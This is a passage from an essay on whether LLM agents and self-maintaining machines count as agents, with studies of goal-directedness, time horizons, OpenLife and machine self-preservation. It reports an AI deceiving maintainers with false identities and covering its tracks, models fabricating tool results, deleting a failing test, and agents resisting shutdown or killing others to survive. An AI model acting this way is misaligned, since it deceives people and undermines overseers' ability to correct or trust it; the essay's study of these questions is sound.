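|---|---|---|
| Taking steps towards a goal and correcting them | No | No |
| Feeling pain or disappointment | No | No |
| Making hard choices and regretting what one gave up | Yes | No |
| Living a life with birth, maturity, decline and death | No | Yes |

The first row describes bare agency, which the immortal woman has whether or not her options close. The next two rows describe much of what makes a life feel human to us, and an immortal could have those things too if Ferrero's conjecture is right. Only the things in the last row require death, by definition. Scheffler's argument is strongest for that row, because a woman who never ages can't grow old alongside her friends or leave the house to her children. She may miss those things badly, but she is still acting as an agent if she goes to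 see her friends because they haven't much time left.

Ferrero leaves open whether she would be glad to live forever, which is a separate question from whether she could act. Even scarce opportunities might all be bad, and every good thing might eventually run out. He warns against assuming that friendship or art could interest us forever just because they do so for eighty years. If they couldn't, the woman might end up like Elina and want to stop living. If the doctor had given her the stronger kind of pill, she could still try to die, but she couldn't succeed.

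## Language models and the agents built from them

A language model and an LLM agent can use the same trained network. Suppose a woman asks a model for the quickest train to York on Sunday, and it names one that doesn't run on Sundays. The model's work ends with that answer, so it receives no feedback when the train doesn't come. An LLM agent built from the same model might look up the train, find no Sunday service and name a different one.

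### Where feedback can enter

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network then takes the longer text as its input. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the example of ChatGPT continuing "Elephants don't play" with "chess". A setting that makes unlikely words more common could produce "video games" instead. Once "video" is in the text, "games" becomes the obvious next word, so an earlier output, used as input, has changed the next output.

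This loop carries information only about the text. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24, writes that 17 × 4 is 58, and gets 398 instead of 408. It can find the mistake by checking its work. But if it writes that a train leaves at 9:15, and the railway has moved the train to 9:40, rereading the text won't reveal the error. Similarly, the woman crossing the dark cellar couldn't find out whether someone had moved the fuse box by counting her steps.

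A user's reply can supply what the text lacks. The chat program sends the model the whole conversation so far, so if the woman writes that there is no 9:15, the model's next answer can take this into account. But she has to do the checking, and Barandiaran and Almendros point out that mistakes accumulate when nobody does. If each step of a fifty-step task has a 98% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, it succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If feedback lets the system correct nine mistakes in ten, the chance rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

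Tools can provide this feedback without a person. A program carries out an action the model has written, such as a search, and adds the result to the text. But the model can also write a false result itself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to test models that reason at length before they act, and found that these models frequently made up the responses that the test environment should have given. The text then contained measurements that nobody had taken, and the feedback no longer came from the environment.

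The last place is training. In the first stage, the network guesses the next token of an existing text, and a procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to make the correct token more probable. Later, people rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Like Ashby's second loop, training changes the rule itself, but engineers decide when to train and what to count as an error. Training usually ends before the public uses the model, although Chai and Railton mention recent methods that keep adapting it during use.

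A language model that answers only once received a great deal of feedback during training and gets some from its own text as it writes, but it gets none about the effects of its answer.

### Repairing a program, step by step

An online shop is supposed to deliver orders of £50 or more for free and charge £5 for delivery on smaller orders. A customer complains that she paid for delivery on a £50 order. The owner gives the problem to an LLM agent that can read and change the shop's code and run its tests.

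1. **Read.** The program gives the model the complaint, the code and a list of possible actions.
2. **Test.** The model writes a request to run the tests. The program runs them and adds the result to the text: an order of exactly £50 paid for delivery and should not have.
3. **Edit.** The code makes delivery free for orders above £50. The model changes this to "£50 or above".
4. **Test again.** That test now passes, but another one fails. A £50 order with a £5 coupon comes to £45 and should pay for delivery, but now gets it free.
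5. **Edit again.** The code applies the £50 rule to the price before the coupon. The old rule happened to give the right result for this order, because £50 isn't above £50. The model changes the code so that it subtracts the coupon first.
6. **Stop.** All the tests pass, the model writes that it has finished, and the program ends the loop.

A model that answers only once could read the same complaint and suggest the same first edit. The shop would give free delivery to some customers who should have paid for it, and the model would receive no feedback about the error. If the code had contained only the first mistake, both systems would have produced the same repair, just as the timer and the thermostat kept their rooms at the same temperature on a mild day.

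We can change the test results to check whether they guide the agent. If the owner secretly replaced the second result with a message that all the tests had passed, an agent that relied on the results would stop there. If the agent still made the second edit, it must have found the coupon mistake some other way, perhaps by rereading the code.

The tests are also the agent's only information about whether the repair works. If the model deleted the coupon test, it would see a message that all the tests had passed while the shop kept losing money. Similarly, holding a candle under a thermostat's thermometer would make it shut off the heat while the room stayed cold.

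Barandiaran and Almendros list five kinds of things engineers add to models to turn them into agents: longer memory, planning, having the model review its own output, tools, and several models working together. In the repair, only the tools show what the code does when it runs. Planning and review are like the search in Flint's more elaborate car, in that they can improve an edit before anyone tries it.

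### What is left after a run

The repair doesn't change the model's weights. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that once training is over, a model keeps no trace of what it has processed, and can use its earlier output only when that output is fed back as input. They compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

The repaired code, any notes the program saved, and perhaps a record of the run do persist, but outside the network. If the shop has another problem next week, the same model starts afresh. It can use a note about the coupons if the program supplies one, and if somebody has altered the note, the model will probably follow the altered version.

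This makes it hard to say what the agent is. The weights persist, but the repair didn't change them, and thousands of other runs may be using them at the same moment. The run contains all the testing and correcting, but it ended when the tests passed. The notes connect one run to the next, but a different company's model could read them too. As with the lorry and its load, we can treat these as different systems and specify which one we mean. The system that repaired the shop's code was the model together with the program and the text of that run. To know whether something pursued a goal for six months, we have to include the notes.

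### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues designed a test to separate the two. They call a model goal-directed to the extent that it uses its capabilities and resources to achieve the goal it has been given, and calculate

GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

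Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average from choosing actions at random, and "full use" is the estimated result if the model made full use of its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means full use and a score of 0 means no better than random.

In one task, the model gets three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging sixteen measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from about 0.8 cm to about 0.2 cm.

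With five blocks, two chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the tallest two average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough, when measuring is its only task, to choose pairs averaging 17.2 cm. If its towers average only 16.3 cm, its score is

(16.3 − 15) / (17.2 − 15) ≈ 0.59.

It loses nothing for the last 0.3 cm, because it isn't skilled enough to gain it.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on this task and three others in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and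 then built a poor tower without taking any more. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it didn't reach the full-use level.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which competes with careful measuring. A person who wanted to get home might also measure each block only once. A high score is weak evidence of agency, too. A thermostat would presumably score close to 1, because it always makes full use of its limited abilities. We can use the score to compare systems that we already take to be pursuing a goal, but not to identify those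 systems. Everitt and colleagues also raise the possibility that language models aren't best understood as agents.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids.

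In open grids, all of the model's moves were among the best available, but in mazes only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against the model relying on a simple habit, such as usually moving right, which would have helped in some grids and hurt in their mirror images.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its behaviour would then reflect both the goal in its instructions and an association from training.

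Finally, Arghal and colleagues trained a small second network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. About 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the reconstructed map had been the real one. They conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

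Some of that agreement would happen by chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many moves would agree with even a wrong map. In a maze, usually only one direction does, and agreement was much lower, at 37%.

The reconstructed goal square could be the representation of a goal that Adams required. But a representation can determine a system's goal only if it affects behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once, and they treat the causal link as an open question. Nobody has yet found a control in this model as simple as a thermostat's dial, which we can turn to make a room warmer.

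### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, which may be quite different from the time the model takes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, though a later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

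A longer horizon might come from greater skill, more persistence or both. An expert who solves a problem in ten minutes may complete more tasks than a novice who spends all night on it, but the novice is at least as persistent. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, count METR's tests among those that confuse intelligence with agency. They propose measuring how consistently a system keeps its preferences, how far it can proceed without supervision, and whether it pursues its goal despite obstacles, but they haven't yet tested this proposal.

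Some reported behaviour is easier to see as the pursuit of a goal. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model researched the people who maintained some software, created several false identities, and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence that AI systems adopt intermediate goals that nobody explicitly gave them.

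These steps would be hard to describe briefly without mentioning their purpose, so they support the claim that some LLM agents have goals in Dennett and Dung's sense. Someone who thinks that an agent's goals must be its own, or that an agent must have something to lose, can accept all this evidence and still deny that the model was an agent.

### Goals from outside

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, based on the three-condition definition of agency. They accept that a model could easily count as an agent if having a mind consisted of drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, a model can't carry an umbrella, but it can infer from a forecast that you need one and tell you to take it.

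A language model fails the condition of individuality because people maintain it. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the model, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it processes. The model fails the normativity condition because the training procedure sets its standard of error, and nothing it does puts its own existence at risk. On this account, it also partly fails the condition of interactional asymmetry, because its output follows passively from the prompt.

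They use the word "operation" for what a machine does, "action" for what an agent does, and "task" for something that can be described either way. The shop's repair would be a task that a programmer completes by acting and an LLM agent completes by operating. This vocabulary is useful to someone who already accepts their verdict, but it can't support the verdict because it assumes that the machine doesn't act.

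In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that algorithms merely mimic agency because they have no goals of their own. He thinks organisms have their own goals because they make and maintain themselves, whereas an algorithm always works for somebody else, even when its designers specify its task only indirectly, through enormous amounts of text.

The agent did repair the shop's code, so the word "mimic" could apply only to its trying to do so. Jaeger's argument that the trying wasn't genuine depends on the claim that a goal from outside can't be a system's own, and the violinist's ambition counts against that claim. His argument would be stronger if it relied on self-maintenance, which distinguishes the violinist from the LLM agent, but he would still face the problem of the starving octopus.

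Jaeger also argues that organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and problems are ill-defined, whereas an algorithm operates in a small world of data that somebody has already put into a definite form. This contrast is less clear when a model can use a tool. The failed coupon test came from running the code, and the model's designers hadn't foreseen it. Jaeger could reply that the result still arrived as tokens in a fixed format, but everything we see reaches the brain as nerve impulses, so a fixed format doesn't by itself make a world small.

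### Capacities and consequences

Chai and Railton reach a more favourable verdict because they treat agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees. They say that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts. An agent built on a later model, if asked to buy a cinema ticket, might check the films, the times and the user's past preferences before paying. People still choose the main goals of most such systems. Chai and Railton don't think agency requires goals to be set this way, since animals and people also form new goals and change old ones, which helps them cope with new circumstances. On this view, an LLM agent that never questions its main goal has some agency, but less than a person.

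Butlin's condition, that an agent must have learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to, divides the cases differently. In the first stage of training, a language model seems to fail this condition, as AlexNet does, because its predictions don't affect what comes next. After "Elephants don't play", the text continues with "chess" whatever the network predicted.

Training on rewards can be different. If engineers let the model write a whole answer and reward the result, its first sentence affects what it can write later. A model might learn to run tests before it declares a repair finished, because doing so usually led to a higher reward. That would make it more like the program that learned to play Atari games. Butlin's condition concerns how the model learned, not whether its latest answer gets feedback, so this model could count as an agent even when it answers only once,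 although the engineers would still have chosen its reward.

### Can an optimiser follow a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of training on rewards could turn a language model into an agent. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. An agent must be able to treat some things as forbidden, whatever it could gain by doing them.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to do one of those things.
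3. Training on human ratings combines every value into a single number, so any value can give way to enough of another.
4. A system that always selects the output with the highest value never stops because continuing is forbidden. It only moves to the next best option.
5. Language models trained in this way are therefore not agents.

Suppose accuracy earns a model 100 points and pleasing the user earns 10. If a false answer would please the user enough to earn another 101 points, the model would give the false answer. Sarma thinks that training a model to refuse harmful requests only changes the points. An external filter that blocks the model's output doesn't help either, because the filter is then following the norm rather than the model.

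The third premise describes training, and it doesn't follow that the trained model works in the same way. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but people don't base every decision on how many descendants it will give them, and some refuse to betray a friend whatever they're offered. Similarly, a model usually answers by calculating probabilities from its weights, not by calculating a reward, and training could in principle have given it weights that produce a refusal in every case of a certain kind. Sarma would reply that this is still a trained disposition, and that the right prompt might overcome it. That is often true of present models, but people also sometimes abandon their principles under pressure.

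Her account also makes it hard to show that anything meets her conditions. She says that external observation can show that the required alarm is absent but can never conclusively show that it is present. We would then have to take other people's word that they have it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns a demanding kind of agency. Bacteria and spiders presumably don't regard anything as forbidden. Sarma says a system without these capacities is an instrument, but a spider isn't anyone's instrument. Her conditions are more plausible as requirements for taking responsibility, and her concern with responsibility is why she objects to people trusting a model's medical or legal advice as they would a professional's.

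Fourie's typology separates some of these questions by classifying agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A company, for example, is a collective, legal, non-human agent because it can make contracts in its own name. Fourie regards an individual, legal, non-human agent as controversial, but argues that an AI system could be one without being a moral agent. The typology doesn't provide a test for whether something acts at all. A court could decide that an LLM agent's ticket purchase was binding without deciding whether the system had a goal of its own.

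### Which objections still apply to an LLM agent?

The table compares a model that suggests one edit to the shop's code with the LLM agent that repairs it.

| Objection | Model answering once | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| It gets no information about what its output does | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| It keeps nothing from one run to the next | Applies | Applies to the weights, but saved notes can persist |
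| It only responds to prompts | Applies | Applies to the whole task, but less clearly to each step |
| Somebody else chose its goal | Applies | Applies to the repair, but not to every step towards it |
| It doesn't maintain itself | Applies | Applies |
| It can't treat anything as forbidden | Applies if Sarma is right | Applies if Sarma is right |

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the additions affect whether a model merely responds. They compare the model to something rolling downhill, and say a carefully designed agent can partly escape its path by reshaping the landscape. In the repair, the model's first edit caused a new test to fail, and this failure became part of its next prompt. The owner started the process but didn't write that prompt. People also act in response to events they didn't start, so needing an initial instruction doesn't seem to disqualify the system from being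 an agent.

The notes might allow something like a habit. An LLM agent could begin every job by reading a note that tells it to check the coupons first, and end by copying the note into the file for the next job. The practice would continue only because the agent kept copying the note. A single copied note falls far short of the network of habits that Barandiaran and Almendros think can ground agency, but it shows that fixed weights don't rule out self-sustaining patterns. Like the nail-biting habit, though, the pattern could persist without doing the agent any good.

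A program could also enforce a prohibition, for example by ending the run whenever the model tried to change the shop's payment records, however useful the change would be. Sarma would call this management from outside. But if the agent consists of the model and the program together, the rule is inside the agent, and her own theory requires an alarm outside the reasoning it interrupts. She can still object that a list of banned actions won't cover cases nobody foresaw.

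Tools and notes don't answer the objection about self-maintenance. Whether or not the repair succeeds, the owner pays for the computer that runs the agent, and engineers replace the computer's broken parts. To answer the objection, somebody would have to build an LLM agent that stopped running unless its own work kept it going. Tools and notes also don't answer Kiefer's objection that digital hardware can't implement desire, because the agent runs on the same kind of hardware as the model.

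## Machines built to depend on their own upkeep

Engineers usually shield machines from the consequences of what they do, as the shop's owner shields the LLM agent by paying for its computer. Some researchers want to remove this protection, hoping that a machine with something to lose will have goals of its own.

### Robots that look after themselves

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. Man and Damasio (2019) raised this question in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* and proposed building machines that regulate their own condition. Animals do this through homeostasis, which keeps their temperature and body chemistry within the limits that allow them to live. A machine that did something similar would aim to preserve itself, and they thought it might also acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would help it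 evaluate its own behaviour.

Paper cuts don't threaten a metal robot, so researchers have suggested making robots from soft materials with sensors inside, which could detect a cut in their skin and start to repair it. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes the researchers' prediction that such a robot would discover basic goals and values for itself instead of getting them from a designer. The designer would still have made the robot vulnerable and given it the aim of preserving itself, but the robot might have to learn what that aim required, as a hungry animal has to learn what is good to eat.

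Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried a much simpler version of the idea. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while controlling its own learning rate, which is how much it adjusts itself after each example. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the current digit. Accepting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the learning rate, and accepting one from 0 to 4 lowered it. For example, if the rate was 0.005 and the digit was a 7, the network tested whether a rate of 0.0055 would help it classify the last 100 images, and accepted the 7 if it did.

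A network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one when the labels stayed the same. But when the researchers swapped the labels of two digits about every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. Man and colleagues conclude that vulnerability can make a network more adaptable.

Their comparison doesn't quite establish this. They also tested a network whose rate wandered at random, but not one that could try out different rates and choose the best without depending on the digits. The ability to choose a good rate might explain the whole advantage. In their outline of the algorithm, the rate changes as the network predicted even when it misreads the digit, so a misreading never has an effect the network hasn't already tested. Nothing switches the network off, so the worst outcome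 is that it learns badly.

### What makes a machine vulnerable

In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give a more general account. They set out two conditions for a physically embodied agent, using names from the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

1. **Being-in-the-world.** The agent's sensors, its policy and the parts it acts with all belong to its environment, so events in the environment can change them.
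2. **Being-towards-death.** Unless the agent does something about it, it drifts towards a terminal state, which no action can get it out of.

They express these conditions in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards. The environment is a set of states, and the agent's actions affect the chance of moving from one state to another. In most simulations, the environment can alter only the agent's policy, through the reward, but in theirs it could also blur the agent's sensors or weaken its motors.

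Suppose a robot on a slippery floor is three steps from a charger and has enough charge for four. It slips on one step in ten, and a slip uses as much charge as a step. It reaches the charger if it slips no more than once, so its chance of getting there is 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 95%. Christov-Moore and colleagues call such a chance, over a given period, the agent's health. With charge for only three steps, the robot's health drops to 0.9³, or about 73%. With charge for two, it will run down whatever it does, so in their terms it has already lost its integrity, even though it is still moving.

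They derive two drives from the two conditions, a homeostatic drive to stay away from terminal states and a drive to increase empowerment, the measure of control that Kiefer also discusses. A robot that has run out of power has no empowerment, like the trapped mouse. One with a full battery and several chargers nearby has a lot, so a robot that seeks empowerment will also tend to keep itself running. They suggest that such agents may come to care for others, partly because a mortal agent can extend its efforts beyond its own life by helping others survive.

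The paper proposes a framework and a plan for simulations but reports no experiments. The first step of its argument has a gap, because a robot can drift towards a terminal state without having any drive to avoid it. If a thousand such robots behaved differently, those that happened to recharge would outlast the rest, so we might expect to find the drive among the survivors. But selection would then have produced the drive, and vulnerability would only have determined what selection favoured. The argument's step to care is even weaker, because Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may gain empowerment by forcing another to serve it.

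They call an agent mortal if it has to contend with terminal states, so their formal conditions require that it can die, but not that it will.

They also expected that agents would probably need more of this vulnerability to work alone for hours or days in open-ended settings. The long time horizon that METR found for Claude Mythos Preview is some evidence against this, although METR's tasks are less open-ended than the settings they had in mind.

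### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six LLM agents that were supposed to earn their own living. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and every call to a language model used some of it. An agent that ran out of money would stop, which the researchers counted as death.

The researchers gave the agents no particular task. A program woke each one at intervals and gave the model its notes, including a description of who it was and how it should act, which the agent could rewrite. The agent could then send messages, use online services, publish something or go back to sleep. People created accounts for the agents, repaired faults and added features that the agents asked for. The first agent, called sami, woke every five minutes at first, and spent much of its daily budget overnight just waking and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval,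 and later let the agents set it themselves.

No agent earned enough to keep going before the starting balance ran out, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day on 9 May 2026. About five weeks later, sami sold a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5, the first income any of the agents had earned by itself.

Masumori and colleagues partly blame websites that require a phone number or a test to prove that the user is human, but they also blame the agents' limited ability to direct their own work. They say a model that can solve a problem it is given is much worse at finding problems whose solution would help it persist.

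The researchers looked for other signs of life in about 10,500 chat messages and 70,000 turns of activity.

| What they measured | What they found | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that an agent sent when nobody had written in the last 15 minutes | It grew until most messages were of this kind | The rise followed a change in the agents' instructions |
| How easily the agents' unprompted writing can be told apart | Hardly at all in early April, most easily in mid-May, and still fairly easily in June | The agents ran on four different models and kept rereading their own notes |
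| Who addresses whom | The others addressed sami most, and an agent called liv addressed others most | There were only six agents |

The change in instructions is the most serious difficulty. The platform's default instructions denied the model any independent goals and forbade it to pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these and described each agent as artificial life, living in the real world. They acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged from what the new description produced. They also kept changing the software during the run, had no comparison group, and didn't hide the project's purpose from the agents. They present OpenLife as a proof of concept and don't claim to have created artificial life.

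### Whose upkeep is it?

An OpenLife agent depends on its balance because people enforce a rule, which the researchers relaxed when the agents couldn't earn enough. People can't waive a bacterium's need for sugar. But a dependence can be real even if it rests on a rule. A tenant has good reason to pay her rent even if her landlord could waive it, as long as he usually wouldn't.

Man and colleagues criticise earlier systems for keeping some number within limits and calling this "homeostatic", when nothing happened to the system itself if the number strayed. We can check whether a system has this flaw by letting the number go out of range. If a program runs just as well with a balance of minus $50, it only keeps track of the balance and doesn't depend on it.

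Even if running out of money stops the program, staying solvent might still be just another task. To test this, researchers could remove every mention of survival, give the agent an unrelated job such as sorting recipes, and see whether it still tried to cover its costs. They could also threaten its existence in a way nobody had described to it, such as by letting the payment card for its server expire. An agent that was only following an instruction to keep its balance above zero might ignore the card.

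Changing the instructions in OpenLife was a rough version of the first test. Running out of money had the same consequence before and after the change, but the agents did much more on their own initiative after it. This suggests that depending on money wasn't enough to make them active. However, other things changed too, and activity isn't the same as upkeep.

Even if an agent passed both tests, engineers might have trained it to protect itself from unfamiliar threats. As with the violinist's ambition, that training alone wouldn't make the goal somebody else's. The tests would at least show whether the agent responds to its actual condition or only to the number its designers set it to track.

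### A deadline and a budget

Imagine two programs that answer letters for paying customers. The owner will delete the first after 30 days, whatever it does. The second runs for as long as it earns its computing costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for a program to pay its own way as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*,

where E[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and *C* is what it costs to run over the same period, including model calls, servers and failed attempts.

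Suppose the second program starts with $50 and gains or loses $10 each day. If gains and losses are equally likely, it meets the condition exactly, but a run of losses is certain to bankrupt it eventually. If it has a 60% chance of gaining each day, its chance of ever going broke is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%. The program might raise its chance of a daily gain from 50% to 60% by doing better work.

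The program with the deadline has no such influence, because it will run for exactly 30 days however well or badly it treats its customers.

| | Deleted after 30 days | Runs while it earns its costs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it certain to end? | Yes | No |
| Can it affect when it ends? | No | Yes |
| Can it fail to answer a letter properly? | Yes | Yes |

Finite existence doesn't seem enough to make something an agent, since a program that did nothing except count the seconds until its deletion would be just as finite. If it were enough, the program with the deadline would have the better claim. The deadline might make that program's opportunities scarce, but Ferrero argued that other things can do that too. Someone who thinks agents need stakes will prefer the program with the budget, since its actions can keep it in existence.

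A program that pays for its own server still differs from an organism in how it survives. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that whoever controls the server can shut the program down, however much money it has. If the program runs out of money but its files survive, somebody could pay the bill a year later and restart it, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart.

### Should a machine age?

In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2023) asks whether designers should give an artificial mind a limited life. He imagines a machine with abilities like ours and the moral worth of a person. It would never have to age as long as it had electricity and spare parts, though an accident could destroy it. Its designers could add code that permanently shuts it down at some point, perhaps a set time after they first switch it on, and the machine could not prevent this.

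This is an ethical question that presupposes an answer to the conceptual one. If only mortal beings could be agents, the machine wouldn't be an agent until its designers added the code. But Gibson assumes that without the code it would already have a mind and a life worth continuing.

Gibson thinks death is normally bad for such a machine, so causing it needs a strong justification. An endless life might lack urgency or become boring, but designers needn't build a machine that procrastinates, and one that was tired of life might be able to end it. A more practical worry is that people would have to supply ageless machines with power forever. Ageing might also end an artificial tyrant, unless it first copied itself or removed the code that made it age. Gibson concludes that building in an end would be prudent, but that this doesn't justify the harm, because the strongest reasons for it concern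 our interests rather than the machine's.

He also argues that limiting an otherwise limitless life is worse than cutting a human life from 80 years to 40. That depends on the risk of accidents. If an ageless machine has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, its life expectancy is about 100 years. A shutdown at 200 years would matter only if the machine survived that long, and its chance of doing so is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The code would therefore shorten its life expectancy by only about 13 years.

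### When a model avoids replacement

In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues that systems do this because they are pursuing a goal, have tools and are aware of their situation, not because they have a survival instinct. If Chin is right, by Omohundro's reasoning a model should accept a replacement that would achieve the model's goal better.

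Another possibility is that models imitate what people write. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put LLM agents in a simulated world without telling them to survive. The researchers did tell each agent that it would die if its energy ran out, and that it could kill others to take theirs. When two agents were close to starving, GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials. After the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", it attacked in 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been only six trials in each condition.

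Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn ways of reasoning about survival from human text. The effect of the extra sentence fits this, since people in stories about games behave differently from people in stories about famine. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. A better test would keep the rules the same and replace words such as "die" and "energy" with neutral ones. Even if a model learned to protect itself by imitation, it might still have the goal of protecting itself, just as children come to want things by copying other children.

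The third possibility is that the model is concerned for itself. Altman (2026) points out in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* that a system that values survival for its own sake may behave just like one that values it as a means. Telling them apart requires a situation in which the two motives conflict. Suppose a system can run for ten more days and score 2 points a day, or press a button that scores 50 points and ends its existence. A system that wants only points will press the button, and one that wants only to keep running won't.

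Masumori and Ikegami came close to this when they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area that would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. GPT-4o's refusals look like concern for itself, but it might have refused because dying would stop it from collecting the treasure.

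Altman proposes fitting a statistical model to records of a system's behaviour and looking for a pattern that indicates the system's motive. His method correctly classified simple programs in a grid world, but it falsely flagged 40% of one group of controls. He had programmed the survival goal into the systems the method was meant to detect, so even a perfect score would show only that the method can find such a goal, not that a system with one cares what happens to it.

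The evidence so far fits the first two explanations better. A person fighting for her life wouldn't usually stop because somebody called it a game. But these experiments don't rule out that some model is concerned for itself, and they don't settle what "itself" would refer to. A model might resist having its weights deleted but be indifferent to each run ending, or the other way round.
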